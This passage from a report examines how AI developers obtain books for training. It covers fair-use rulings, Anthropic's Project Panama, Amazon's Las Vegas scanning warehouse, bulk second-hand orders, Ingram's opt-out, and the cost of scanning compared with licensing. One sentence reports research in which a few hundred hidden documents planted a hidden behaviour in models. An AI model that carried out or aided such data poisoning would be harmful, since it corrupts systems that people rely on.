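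The answer depends on *q*, and there are good reasons to think that *q* is small. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the rap group 2 Live Crew had offered to pay for permission to parody "Oh, Pretty Woman", and the owner had refused. The Supreme Court held that asking for permission did not count against the group, since a user may simply want to avoid litigation. In *Bill Graham*, the Second Circuit said that a publisher's willingness to pay for some images did not stop it from making fair use of others. A single licence would therefore not end the fair-use strategy as a matter of law.

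The argument is more convincing as a point about evidence. Meta wanted to argue that there was no practical way to license books, and the plaintiffs could have used a signed contract for even a few hundred titles against that claim.

*Texaco* also directs courts to the market as a whole, not only to the defendant's own purchases. Meta could refuse every licence and still face evidence of what Microsoft paid HarperCollins, so refusing protects a developer's defence only if other developers refuse too. In April 2023 there were few public deals. OpenAI's agreement with the Associated Press, one of the first with a major news organisation, came that July. Now that Wiley, Informa and HarperCollins have all sold training rights, one more contract adds little to the evidence, so signing one probably weakens the defence much less than it would have when Meta stopped seeking licences.

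### Developers that license and still claim fair use

Microsoft licensed HarperCollins's books in 2024. In 2026 it told the Manhattan court that training on books and news articles is fair use and asked for judgment in its favour, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. OpenAI makes the same defence, though it has signed agreements with news publishers since 2023, including one with News Corp reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Neither company seems to have believed that paying some copyright owners would oblige it to pay all of them. Meta agreed in October 2024 to pay Reuters for news that its chatbot could use in answers, and Judge Chhabria still ruled in Meta's favour in June 2025.

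These examples count against a large *q*, though not decisively. Microsoft's contract covered a limited selection of non-fiction, so its lawyers can describe it as an experiment. The Reuters agreement was for answering questions about current events, which is a different use from training. News publishers also offer a continuous supply of new articles, whose value may have outweighed any legal risk. An old novel comes with no such supply, so legal risk is a larger part of a developer's decision to license it.

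The decided cases do not show that buying licences weakens the defence. Anthropic and Meta won on training without having licensed books for it, but neither judge gave that as a reason. Ross lost without having licensed anything. The Manhattan court's decision on Microsoft should be more informative, because the company has bought the kind of licence that the authors suing it say it should have bought for their books.

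If judges there or on appeal begin to count lost training fees, buying print copies will not help developers with this part of the defence. An author whose book a developer scanned from a $5 paperback has lost the same training fee as an author whose book it downloaded from Library Genesis. Buying the book answers the objection that the copy was stolen, and may earn the author a small royalty if the book was new, but the claim for the unpaid licence would be just as strong.

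## What developers have chosen, and how far e-book terms explain it

A developer that buys and scans a paperback may still face a claim for an unpaid training fee, yet several of the largest developers have bought paper books in bulk. The evidence varies in strength. A federal judge's findings and unsealed company documents describe what Anthropic did, a tracking device led reporters to Amazon, and authors suing Apple accuse it of running a similar project. Second-hand booksellers in several countries also received very large orders in 2026, but nobody has traced most of these to a final buyer. There is much less evidence about why the buyers wanted paper instead of e-books.

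### From pirated files to Project Panama

Anthropic could have bought books when it began collecting them in 2021. According to the fair-use order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it preferred piracy to what its co-founder and chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog". Another co-founder, Ben Mann, knew that the collections he downloaded that year were pirated. Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated files "for legal reasons".

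In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world" with as little slog as possible. That spring Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licensing books for training, but he let the conversations lapse. Judge Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had continued, because another technology company soon reached one with a major publisher. Turvey's team instead wrote to large distributors and retailers, asking to buy print books in bulk for a "research library".

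In January 2026 a judge unsealed more than 4,000 pages of documents from the case. *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026) reprints parts of the Washington Post's report on them. Anthropic called the operation Project Panama. An internal planning document described it as an effort to "destructively scan all the books in the world" and included the sentence "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this."

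Anthropic staff first considered buying from libraries, including the New York Public Library and an unnamed new one that was "chronically underfunded". They also noted that the Strand, a large New York bookshop, was interested in supplying used books, though the shop says it never sold Anthropic any. Anthropic eventually bought from trade suppliers, often tens of thousands of books at a time. These suppliers included the second-hand retailers Better World Books and World of Books, a British company. The publishing journalist Jane Friedman also names the wholesalers Ingram and Baker & Taylor.

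Within about a year, Anthropic had spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books, or between a few dollars and a few tens of dollars a book. The exact number is unclear, though Friedman puts the English-language total at possibly a million or more.

Anthropic wanted as many titles as it could get. According to one document quoted by Friedman, having every book was more useful for training than having a smaller number of the most acclaimed ones, although Anthropic gave self-published books a low priority because it considered them "lower quality". This fits Judge Alsup's finding that the company prized good writing, if "good" meant competently edited rather than outstanding. *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on Anthropic’s Plan to Scan Every Book* (Hershberger, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated there were about 130 million unique books in the world. Anthropic's scanning contractor,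 Datamation, said it could process between 500,000 and two million books in six months, so even at full speed it would have needed more than 30 years to scan them all.

Project Panama may well have continued after the authors' case settled. The Korea Daily's *Anthropic Used Books* (2026) found shipping records for two loads of used books that the British branch of Better World Books sent to Datamation in February and April 2026. Together the loads weighed about 26 tonnes, which the newspaper estimated to be roughly 66,000 books, assuming 400 grams each. Both companies worked on Project Panama, but the records do not name the final customer.

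Nippan, a Japanese book wholesaler, sold books to Anthropic, but it is uncertain whether Anthropic used them for training. Nippan says it shipped everything on a list that Anthropic supplied, according to Entangled Text's *380-publisher Japanese group presses Nippan over out-of-print books sold to Anthropic* (2026). The newspaper Yomiuri put the sale at tens of thousands of books. Publishers then found that many of the titles were out of print or out of stock. On 24 November 2026 their association asked Nippan to find out from Anthropic whether it had trained on the books.

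### Amazon's scanning site in Las Vegas

In July 2026 a bookseller received an order for about 1,000 books through Biblio, an online marketplace that hides its buyers' names. The seller suspected an AI company and agreed to put an Apple AirTag, a tracking device, in one of the books. Maiberg (2026), in *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, followed the signal for the technology news site 404 Media. The book flew from California to Milwaukee, spent about two weeks in a distributor's warehouse in Kenosha, Wisconsin, and then went by truck to an Amazon building in Las Vegas. A unit called VGT3, whose logo is a dinosaur holding a book, occupies part of that building.

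In 404 Media's *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training*, an anonymous employee described the work at the warehouse. Staff unpack the books and scan their barcodes to remove duplicates. Others slice off the spines with a machine, feed the loose pages through one of 20 to 25 fast scanners, and throw the paper into large boxes. Many of the first books were new. Others looked like discarded library stock, some of it from the University of London. The employee also saw German and Russian books and pallets of Japanese ones, some still sealed.

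A second book, in which a seller in the Pacific Northwest had hidden a tracker, also went through Kenosha to northern Las Vegas and stopped near at least two Amazon facilities. It then went on to a spot in Mexicali, Mexico, where a map shows a large recycled-paper plant. Dow Jones' *AI's Need for Content Has Put Rare-Book Dealers in a Bind*, a copy of a Wall Street Journal report, describes that journey and quotes a Reddit post from about August 2025 on the work at VGT3: "All we do is scan books."

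There is little doubt that Amazon buys books, scans them and destroys them, but the evidence that it does this to train AI is more indirect. Amazon's spokesperson said only that it buys books "to help develop and improve the products and services our customers use". Managers first told staff that the scans were for Kindles. The employee doubted this, because publishing a book on Kindle requires the publisher's permission, and later came to believe that the scans were for AI. The employee is probably right, because Amazon would gain little by making Kindle editions of random second-hand books it had no right to sell, while an AI developer could use almost any of them.

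### Bulk orders to second-hand booksellers

In 2026 many second-hand dealers received orders for dozens or hundreds of unrelated books at once. The buyers used names such as Red Sparrow Project, Blue Finch Project and Green Parrot Project, and had the books sent to logistics warehouses. James Payne, a dealer in Brooklyn, sold titles including *Home Long-Term Oxygen Treatment in Italy* and *Marriage Litigation in Medieval England*, and his revenue roughly doubled from the year before.

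Reporters and booksellers have traced only a few of these orders or shipments, and not all of them to a final buyer:

| Order or shipment | Furthest point traced | Final buyer |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 books through Biblio, July 2026 | Amazon building in Las Vegas | Amazon |
| Pacific Northwest seller's first tracked book, sold through Alibris | Address in Addison, Illinois, matching a book-scanning company's | Unknown |
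| Pacific Northwest seller's second tracked book | Las Vegas, then Mexicali | Probably Amazon |
| Two loads from Better World Books to Datamation | Datamation | Unknown, possibly Anthropic |
| Up to 60 orders a day at Half Moon Used Books, New York state | Alibris, the marketplace | Unknown |
| 5,000 obscure titles from a Galway bookshop | None | Unknown |
| Orders of €10,000 to €50,000 from Berlin dealers | None | Unknown |

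*A 'bananas' order for 5,000 obscure titles from a bookshop in Galway* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports the Galway and Berlin orders. Booksellers in both cities, like many elsewhere, suspect that AI companies are behind such orders, but for most of the orders there is no other evidence of a link to AI.

Part of the suspicion rests on buyers' strong preference for books with ISBNs, the numbers that have identified each edition of a book since the late 1960s. One seller told 404 Media that the very large orders never included rare books without an ISBN, a detail quoted by FlowingData, a data-visualisation site. A company trying to scan every book once would want a number to track which books it had already scanned, and the barcode check at Amazon's site seems to serve that purpose. A collector or a university would be more likely to order by subject.

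The buyers also cared little about price. Jessica DuPont, who runs Half Moon Used Books, normally got one or two orders a month through Alibris. When orders surged in March, she raised her prices by 10 per cent and the orders kept coming, according to *The AI Book Devourer Is Feasting on New York's Bookstores*, a report by the New York news site Hell Gate. She earned about $38,000 in two months, after Alibris took its 20 per cent commission. Alibris told her that the orders came from a new client and that it did not know where the books ended up. She noticed that the buyers placed a separate order for each book, which she took to be an attempt to hide the destination.

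TechSpot, a technology site, reported that ISBNdb, which keeps a database of books, had advertised a service that would source between 1,000 and a million printed books for AI developers and keep the developers' identities secret. After press coverage, ISBNdb removed the page advertising the service. 404 Media reported that ISBNdb wrote on its website that it had never bought, scanned or sold a book and that the page was "a test of market interest". The page therefore shows that a company saw possible demand, but not who placed the orders.

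*Zoom Books Responds To Accusations of Selling Books For AI Scraping* (Somers, 2026) reports that Zoom Books, a Canadian trader accused of buying books in Spain for AI companies, called the claim "categorically false". The company said it does not digitise or destroy books for any purpose, and told a Swiss broadcaster that its bulk purchases were part of its normal recycling and trading business. A trader can say this honestly without knowing what its customers do with the books, just as Alibris did not know what its customers did. Anthropic's denial is narrower, because a spokesperson said only that none of its programmes buys and destroys "rare or antiquarian books", which does not rule out ordinary used ones.

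At least one sender, a woman who said she worked for 2077AI, identified herself when she emailed Pieter de Vries, an antiquarian dealer in Haarlem, a spreadsheet of 3,001 ISBNs and asked for a quote including shipping to China. De Vries told Fortune he took the email for spam (Sataua, 2026, *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was ‘spam’*). Most of the titles were academic books from 2020 and 2021, from publishers such as Elsevier, Wiley and Routledge. The email did not mention AI, and 2077AI did not answer Fortune's questions.

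### Why buy paper?

A developer that buys paper has passed over both training licences and retail e-books. The explanations that people offer often cover only one of these choices:

| Explanation | Why not a training licence? | Why not a retail e-book? |
|---|---|---|
| E-book terms and locks | Does not explain it | Explains it |
| Slow negotiation | Explains it | Does not explain it |
| Price | Explains it | Explains little |
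| No e-book edition | Explains part of it | Explains it for those titles |
| Text older than AI writing | Does not explain it | Explains little |
| The June 2025 ruling | Explains it for later projects | Explains part of it |

The explanation with the best evidence is that negotiating licences is slow. Amodei wanted to avoid the "slog", Turvey's instructions repeated the point, and Anthropic's talks with publishers ended almost as soon as they began. Meta gave a similar reason for dropping its licensing talks. But Anthropic could also have avoided negotiation by buying retail e-books.

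The evidence on price comes mainly from *Hendrix v. Apple*, a copyright suit. The Bookseller's *Apple accused of scanning physical books for AI training in US* reports that court documents accuse Apple of expanding a scanning project after finding it cheaper to buy and digitise books than to license e-books from publishers. The court has kept some details of the project sealed. The allegation is plausible because HarperCollins's fee was $5,000 a title, while Anthropic seems to have paid at most a few tens of dollars for each paper book. That gap would also explain why buyers did not haggle with DuPont over a few extra dollars. But retail e-books are not much more expensive than paper. A popular one costs about $13, and a developer that bought it would save on shipping, cutting and scanning.

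Some titles were available only on paper. Sellers reported bulk orders that included a guide to an Irish savings scheme of 20 years ago and a book about a Swedish comedy team from the 1960s. Neither publisher had much reason to produce a digital edition. The Japanese publishers found out-of-print books on Nippan's list. A used copy may be the only lawful copy of such a book for sale, and a developer may be unable to find anyone who could license the text.

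This explanation does not fit other books in the same batches. Amazon's staff unpacked new books still in their wrapping, and the 2077AI list consisted mostly of recent titles from academic publishers that routinely sell e-books. Anthropic bought print copies of all nine books in the *Bartz* case, including recent novels. It already had pirated files of at least six of them, so for those it was probably paying to own a lawful copy rather than to obtain the text.

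Another theory is that developers want writing from before the AI boom. Models trained on AI-generated text can get worse over time, an effect called model collapse, and a book printed before 2022 is almost certain to be free of such text. ISBNdb made this its main sales pitch. The theory explains why a developer would prefer older books, but it affects the choice of format only where an older book has no e-book edition, because an e-book of a 2015 novel contains the same words as the paperback.

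Judge Alsup's June 2025 ruling could explain what other companies did next, but not Anthropic's Project Panama, which began more than a year earlier. The plaintiffs in the Apple case allege that the company began its scanning programme, Project Borders, in 2025, according to The Publisher's *Apple ran its own book scanning project, court papers say* (2026). Meta's equivalent, Project Vellum, dates from the same year. A developer that studied the ruling would have good reason to copy Anthropic's procedure exactly, because no judge had approved doing the same with an e-book. ISBNdb cited the ruling in its marketing.

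The timing is too vague to settle the question. "2025" may mean January, before the ruling, when lawsuits over shadow libraries had already given every developer a reason to find another source. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, agreed that August, gave them a stronger reason. Turvey's appointment may explain more about Anthropic than any ruling does. He had worked on a scanning project that the courts approved in 2015, and he would have known how to run another.

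### How much of the choice e-book terms explain

The clearest statement of the explanation based on e-book terms is in a Publishers Weekly report on a letter that Ingram sent to publishers in January 2026. After describing how AI companies were buying physical books to scan, the magazine noted that e-books are usually licensed, on retailers' terms that often limit copying, printing, sharing or reselling. The contrast is accurate, and it would give a developer an obvious legal reason to choose paper. But this is a journalist's description of the rules rather than a developer's explanation of its decision, and Ingram's letter does not mention e-books.

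The court findings and press reports about Anthropic, Amazon and Apple contain no direct evidence that a developer bought consumer e-books in bulk or decided against it, such as an invoice for thousands of Kindle books or a lawyer's email warning staff not to buy them. A developer may still have bought them. Bulk orders for paperbacks became public because they passed through hundreds of small shops whose owners discussed them with each other. Only the retailer would see a bulk order for e-books, and it might not publicise it.

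The Apple allegation comes closest, but it concerns the cost of licensing e-books "from publishers". Apple runs its own e-book shop, so the phrase probably means a deal that would have let it train on the files. If so, Apple was comparing paper with a training licence, and the allegation is not evidence of whether it considered buying e-books as an ordinary customer would.

Amazon and Apple are two of the largest e-book retailers. They write the terms that bind Kindle and Apple Books customers, and they control the DRM. An outside developer that buys a Kindle book has to worry about Amazon's ban on commercial use and about section 1201, but Amazon does not need to break its own encryption to read a file on its own servers. Amazon still bought paper copies, cut them up and scanned them, so consumer terms and DRM cannot be the reason it used paper.

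A more likely reason is the agreements under which publishers supply e-books to retailers. These are private, but they presumably allow a retailer to sell a book to readers and not to train a model on it. Using the files anyway would risk a relationship worth far more than the text. The retailer also would not own the copies, as Judge Alsup's reasoning on scans requires. If this is right, licensing did push Amazon and Apple towards paper, but through their contracts with publishers rather than the terms readers accept.

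The retail terms probably mattered more to a developer without an e-book shop, such as Anthropic. Anthropic wanted lawful copies of books whose text it already had, and it chose the more laborious way to get them. E-book terms and locks are a good explanation for that choice, and so is ease of supply. A wholesaler can sell 50,000 paperbacks on one invoice, while an online shop is set up to sell e-books to individual readers, one account at a time. Nobody has shown which of these reasons mattered more to Turvey.

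E-book terms matter least for the obscure books that dominated the 2026 orders, because many of them are not sold as e-books. If retailers removed every restriction from their e-books, developers would probably buy fewer new paperbacks but would still need used copies of older titles.

### Ingram's opt-out

Ingram told publishers that AI companies' purchases of physical books were a "growing trend in the wholesale book market". It said the "right of first sale" permits these purchases and lets buyers use what they have bought as they see fit, including for training models. This overstates the first-sale doctrine, which does not cover copying.

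Ingram then offered publishers a form to request that it not "knowingly" and "directly" sell their books to AI companies for training. The request covers a publisher's whole catalogue and all future sales. A wholesaler is free to choose its customers, so Ingram can lawfully refuse these orders. Publishers can thus block such sales of new books by one of the main suppliers to Project Panama without first winning a lawsuit.

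The wording of Ingram's opt-out limits its effect. Ingram promised only "reasonable efforts" and admitted that it may not know the purpose of a purchase. A buyer's name may not reveal a link to an AI company, as with Blue Finch Project, and Alibris could not identify the final customer even after DuPont asked. The promise also covers only sales made "directly", so a developer can still buy through a bookshop or trading company that Ingram supplies. Bernoff, in *Ingram lets publishers opt out of sales to AI companies*, argues that the opt-out will not work, partly because distributors rarely sell directly to technology companies. However, Friedman's list of Anthropic's suppliers suggests that Ingram has made at least some such sales.

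A developer needs only one copy of each title, so the opt-out fails once the developer gets a copy some other way, which is easy for most titles. Ingram has no control over used copies, which made up much of what Anthropic bought, and the first-sale doctrine lets their owners sell to anybody.

Second-hand dealers have strong reasons to sell, too. DuPont said the orders let her keep her two assistants. Mike Floreani, who sells used books online from Texas, said the titles he had supplied were dead stock he had considered recycling. Scott Brown, a dealer in Portland, Oregon, objected to sending an inscribed copy of a Ray Bradbury book to a buyer whose shipping name included the word "SCAN". He asked another dealer to send an unsigned copy instead, so the buyer still got the text.

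Bernoff notes that authors cannot use the form because Ingram deals only with publishers. An author who objects to training has to persuade the publisher to withdraw its entire list. A publisher might hesitate to do that if it also hopes to sell AI licences through Ingram, which promotes its own licensing programme.

Some in the trade want distributors to go further. One book distributor, in *HN Statement Printed books AI and rights*, argues that a seller who fills an order despite good reason to suspect mass copying for AI is knowingly helping to infringe publishers' and authors' rights. That argument may have some force in countries where scanning books for commercial training is unlawful. In the United States it depends on the outcome of the fair-use cases, because a seller cannot be liable for assisting an infringement if the buyer's copying was lawful.

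Japanese publishers have fewer legal options because Japan's exception for data analysis has no opt-out. They are putting pressure on Nippan instead and have asked for an inquiry desk where authors can find out whether Anthropic bought their books.

Ingram's policy may also change with its owner. *The Ingram Content Group Is for Sale* (Albanese, 2026) reported that the company put itself up for sale in December 2026. Ingram said it wanted a buyer that would preserve its culture, but the opt-out is a promise in a letter, and a new owner could decide that the AI orders were worth more than the goodwill of the publishers who had refused them.

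## Could licences replace paper copies?

A developer that cannot buy from Ingram can usually get the same titles second-hand, so publishers probably cannot force developers off paper. They would have to offer licences that developers prefer. Of the five criteria of coverage, cost, text quality, permitted uses and legal safety, paper is well ahead on coverage and the price of acquiring a text, while licences are ahead on legal safety. The value of that safety depends on how likely the courts are to eventually reject the fair-use defence for bought books, which nobody knows.

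### Which titles can a developer license?

Anthropic aimed to scan every book in the world. According to Brown, in *Thoughts on Bookselling in the Age of AI*, its lawyers defined a book as a written work with a 10- or 13-digit ISBN, which excludes most books printed before about 1970. A million different titles with ISBNs is therefore a useful test case.

All of these titles exist on paper, although some take time to find. Many have no e-book edition, because large publishers began issuing most new titles as e-books only around 2010 and have converted older ones selectively. A fair guess is that fewer than half of a random million titles are on sale as e-books.

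A publisher can license a book for training without an e-book, because it can scan a paper copy itself, but the developer must be able to find the book's owner, which libraries have found difficult. In a study published in 2011, the British Library looked for the owners of 140 books published between 1870 and 2010. It spent about four hours on each book and still classed 43 per cent of those in copyright as orphan works, meaning books with at least one owner it could not identify or reach. Around 2000, Carnegie Mellon University's libraries asked publishers for permission to put a random sample of books online. They could not locate the publishers of about a fifth of the books, and got permission for about a quarter.

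If the Carnegie Mellon proportions held for a million ISBN titles, a developer could find owners for about 800,000 and license about 250,000. It might license more because, unlike the libraries, it could offer money, which would persuade some owners. It might license fewer because some owners would refuse at any price to help build AI, which the libraries were not doing.

The catalogues on offer are smaller still. Wiley's Nexus had nearly 100,000 books in June 2026. *Dutch Publishers Launch Opt-In AI Licensing Platform* (Hershberger, 2026) reports that four publishing companies and a distributor in the Netherlands launched Bookpact.ai that month, where publishers choose whether to license their books. Other publishers are interested but cautious. 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Trying to Get MIT Press Books* reports that AI companies had approached MIT Press, which asked its authors for their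 views before making any deal.

No American developer can license an orphan work at any price. In 2008 the US Senate passed a bill to limit damages against people who had searched diligently for an owner, but the House did not. The UK government sells licences for orphan works, but they cover use only in the UK and last at most seven years. An EU directive from 2012 lets libraries and similar institutions digitise orphan works after a diligent search, but it does not cover companies.

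Out-of-print books with known authors are easier to license, though the publisher may no longer hold the rights. Many contracts return them to the author once a book goes out of print, so a publisher's old catalogue can list thousands of titles that the publisher can no longer license. The developer then has to deal with the authors or their heirs one at a time.

### One million titles on paper

The cost of a paper title to a developer is

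purchase + shipping + scanning + (chance of losing in court × damages per work)

The best evidence on purchase prices comes from Jessica DuPont's shop in Troy, New York. She received $38,000 in two months after a 20 per cent commission, so the buyers paid about $47,500. Hell Gate reports that orders reached 60 a day, so she sold at most about 3,600 books, at an average of at least $13 each. Anthropic probably paid less for bulk lots from the big second-hand companies. Scarce titles cost much more. Brown sold four books for $439, or about $110 each, to buyers he took to be AI companies.

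Consumer prices give a rough guide to the cost of shipping and scanning. Greenspun (2021) mailed books to 1DollarScan, a service that cuts off the spines, and paid about $1 a book in postage and $1 per 100 pages for scanning. Park lists text recognition at another $1 per 100 pages. If postage is now $2, a 300-page book costs $8 to ship, scan and convert into text. SecureScan's *How Much Does It Cost to Scan a Document?* gives a national average of 7 to 12 cents a page, but that is a vendor's figure for paper documents in general. At that rate, scanning alone would cost $21 to $36. A company with its own machines should pay much less.

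So a typical title costs about $21, and a million would cost about $21 million. If every title were as scarce as Brown's four, they would cost about $118 million.

Losing a lawsuit could cost far more. Anthropic's settlement came to about $3,000 a work, a reasonable estimate of what a losing developer would pay. Courts can award much more, and Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* puts Anthropic's theoretical liability at over $70 billion, using the maximum of $150,000 a work for wilful infringement. A developer that followed Judge Alsup's ruling would have a good defence against a charge of wilful infringement.

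| Chance of losing | Expected damages per title | Total per title | One million titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $21 | $21 million |
| 5% | $150 | $171 | $171 million |
| 10% | $300 | $321 | $321 million |
| 30% | $900 | $921 | $921 million |
| 100% | $3,000 | $3,021 | $3.02 billion |

The total per title is also the highest licence fee that a developer should accept at that level of risk. HarperCollins's fee of $5,000 is above every figure in the column. At that price a million titles would cost $5 billion, and even a developer certain to lose in court would do better with paper. The HarperCollins licence also lasts only three years.

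The table overstates the cost of paper in two ways. Only owners who registered their books in time can claim statutory damages, and many did not. Owners whom nobody can find are unlikely to sue. But the table also omits a possible cost: a court could order a developer to destroy its scans, and perhaps the models trained on them, which might cost more than the damages.

A single appeals court ruling could also affect all the titles at once. A developer with a 10 per cent chance of losing has an expected loss of $300 million, but it would pay either nothing or $3 billion. A large company could survive paying $3 billion, and a cautious one might pay extra for licences to avoid the risk. A start-up could not survive it, but might ignore the risk because bankruptcy would limit its losses.

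### The same million at a catalogue price

Wiley's Nexus earned roughly $190 for each book in its catalogue in the 2026 financial year. It is a crude average, but it is closer than $5,000 to what a developer would pay for a large academic collection. At $190 a title, a million titles cost $190 million. Paper costs the same when

$21 + (chance of losing × $3,000) = $190

which gives a chance of about 5.6 per cent. A developer that thinks its risk is higher than that should prefer the licence. The switching point moves a great deal with the fee and the damages:

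| Licence fee per title | If damages are $750 | If damages are $3,000 | If damages are $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Never switches | Never switches | 17% |
| $1,000 | Never switches | 33% | 3.3% |
| $190 | 23% | 5.6% | 0.6% |

Few lawyers would put the risk below 6 per cent, because developers have only one trial judge's ruling to rely on and it is being challenged from several directions. On these numbers, a developer should already prefer a catalogue licence at $190 to buying the same books on paper. Yet developers are buying a lot of paper books, and part of the reason must be that nobody sells a catalogue of a million titles.

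Negotiating title by title is too slow and expensive to fill the gap. Four hours of searching for the owner, at $40 an hour, adds $160 a title before the developer has offered any money. A million titles would take four million hours, or a year's work for more than 2,000 people. A good register of owners would cut this time sharply. ARROW, a rights database funded by the EU, reduced searches to a few minutes each, but the United States has no equivalent.

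Suppose a developer licenses the 250,000 titles it can get at $190 each and buys the other 750,000 on paper, that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing in court, and that the owners of the 200,000 orphan works never sue. The expected cost is about $228 million, compared with about $261 million for buying everything on paper. The saving is only an eighth because most of the risk comes from the 550,000 titles whose owners could be found but would not sign. Authors who refuse a licence are also the most likely to sue, and signing with the willing owners gives them evidence that a licensing market exists.

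### A publisher's file or a scan

Small error rates in text recognition add up. An 80,000-word book has about 480,000 characters. Software that reads 99 per cent of them correctly leaves 4,800 errors, or about one word in 17. At 99.9 per cent there are 480 errors, fewer than two a page. Modern software should reach the higher figure on a clean paperback. A language model can tolerate that many errors, though a publisher's file would avoid them.

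For older books, however, the publisher may have no file. De Gruyter and Brill, two old European academic presses that merged in 2024, had this problem when they built a digital archive of more than 68,000 titles. Sawyers, in *How to Digitize 68,000 Books Without Losing Your Sense of Humor*, interviewed two people who worked on it. Florian Hofbauer of De Gruyter said the company had no lists of its past titles. Katinka Bratvold took over Brill's project when 3,000 books were online and the target was more than 11,000. Brill had some print files and some books in warehouses, and had to find the rest, borrowing some from Dutch libraries and buying others second-hand.

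The team scanned borrowed books carefully and could cut up the ones it had bought. A publisher that wanted its own backlist in digital form thus did much the same as Anthropic. A developer that licenses a scholarly book from the 1970s may therefore receive a scan, in which case the publisher's file largely loses its advantage. The file keeps that advantage for recent books, which publishers produced digitally and which are also the most likely to have a willing licensor.

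One advantage of scanning is that a developer can keep the page images and run better recognition software on them later, at little cost. Greenspun's 2015 desktop computer processed 28 books in four hours, so a hundred like it could process a million in about 60 days.

Some sellers of paper also claim an advantage in quality. The Next Web's *AI firms are buying up old books* reports that authors have begun to hide text in their work that damages models trained on it, and cites research in which 250 to 500 such documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour. A book printed before 2022 is free of such text, and a receipt proves where it came from. This is a good reason to prefer old books to the web, but a weak one to prefer paper to a licensed file, since a contract with the publisher also documents the source.

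Scanning is faster than licensing, but scanning companies may exaggerate their speed. ARC Document Solutions says in a press release, *ARC to Show Ai4 Attendees How Physical Collections Can Become AI-Ready Data*, that it captures about five million images a day and processes about two million books a month. That is only about 75 images a book, too few for an ordinary book even if each image shows two pages. At 300 images a book, ARC would scan about 500,000 books a month. It could still scan the million titles in two months, sooner than most publishers could get answers from their authors.

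### Permitted uses and legal safety

Licences add limits that a developer's own scans do not have. Publishers Weekly reports that Bookwire, a German distributor, offers both time-limited AI licences and more expensive perpetual ones, and that some licences limit output to 50 or 100 words.

Licences can also permit uses that a paper purchase cannot. A developer would have a weak legal case for using scanned paperbacks if it wanted to share the text with a partner, quote long passages to users or publish a model that has memorised some books, since Judge Alsup approved only scans that stayed inside the company. A publisher that held the rights could license all three uses.

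A licence protects the developer only if the publisher holds the training right, so the developer can ask the publisher to promise that it does and to cover the loss if it does not. A large publisher's promise is worth having, but a small publisher might not be able to pay if several hundred of its authors sued. Scanning paper copies carries a different risk, because its legality depends on a question of law that no contract can settle.

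### If a court rules against scanning

An appeals court could reject either the scanning or the training, and the consequences would be quite different.

If US courts held that scanning a purchased book is infringement but training on a lawfully obtained file is fair use, developers would stop buying paper books and look for files they could own. Unlocked e-books sold without restrictive terms would become valuable to them, while Kindle books would be no more useful than before. Out-of-print books with no digital edition would drop out of American training sets, unless a library or publisher had already scanned them lawfully.

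If the court held that training itself is infringement, developers would need permission to train on either paper books or e-books. Licences would no longer compete with a $21 alternative, so their price could rise towards what the text is worth to the developer. The owners of popular backlists would benefit. Orphan works would become unusable because nobody could grant permission.

Developers could also copy books abroad. Japan allows copying for data analysis, including by companies. Singapore's 2021 copyright law does too, provided the user has lawful access, and it overrides contract terms that forbid such copying. A company could ship paperbacks to Japan or buy e-books in Singapore, although it would still have to deal with the e-books' digital locks. No court has decided whether it could then sell the finished model in the United States without legal trouble.

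### Collective and statutory licences

Norway has the best working example of a licence that covers books whose copyright owners never signed it. The National Library of Norway agreed with Kopinor, which represents Norwegian authors and publishers, to put Norwegian books published up to 2000 online. The agreement is an extended collective licence, so it also covers copyright owners outside Kopinor. People with Norwegian internet addresses can read the books free on a site called Bokhylla. Under the original 2012 agreement, the library paid about a third of a krone per page each year, or roughly $8 a year for a 250-page book.

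Bokhylla's licence covers reading and does not let a company train a commercial model. But it shows that one agreement can license a whole country's books at a modest price, without first finding most of their owners. The library could supply the text because publishers must by law deposit copies with it, and it had been scanning them for years. A developer with a collective licence but no such library would still need a copy of each book, and for many titles it would keep buying paper copies as well as paying the licence fee.

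The main objection to opt-out collective licensing is that it binds owners to a deal they may never have heard of. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a French scheme that let a collecting society license out-of-print books unless the author objected, because the law did not ensure that each author was told. The EU has since given such schemes a firmer legal basis, with conditions on publicity and opt-outs. Another objection is that the collecting organisation may eventually spend money collected for orphan works on its members, who did not write them.

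The United States came close to such a scheme in 2008, when Google, the Authors Guild and a group of publishers proposed a settlement of their dispute over book scanning. It would have let Google sell access to out-of-print books unless the copyright owners opted out, and required Google to pay owners at least $60 for each book already scanned. Judge Denny Chin rejected it in 2011, partly because he thought that Congress should decide what happens to orphan works. Congress has not done so. A class settlement might still create something similar, since it binds every class member who does not opt out, but the *Bartz* settlement deliberately covered only past conduct.

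A statutory licence would go further by removing the owner's right to refuse. American law has had one for recorded songs since 1909. Once a song is out, anyone may record a new version for a fee that the government sets. In December 2025 a committee appointed by the Indian government proposed a similar rule for AI. Developers could train on any lawfully accessed work and would pay royalties through a central body once they earned money from the model.

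Supporters like the certainty that a developer would be covered for all one million titles, including orphans, and that every identifiable author would be paid. Under the cost model, a developer would welcome any fee below its expected damages, so it should accept $100 a title if it thinks its chance of losing in court is above 3.3 per cent. Authors have two strong objections. Some do not want their books used for training at any price, and the licence would take that choice away. The fee would also depend on lobbying as much as on value, with the largest technology companies on one side. If it were set near the price of a used paperback, authors would have given up the right to sue for very little.

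### Files sold outright and shared collections

Publishers could compete with paper copies by selling developers unlocked files to keep and analyse, which would require no change in the law. In 2024, the Digital Public Library of America and a distributor, Independent Publishers Group, announced a similar deal that lets libraries own e-books from dozens of small publishers instead of renting them.

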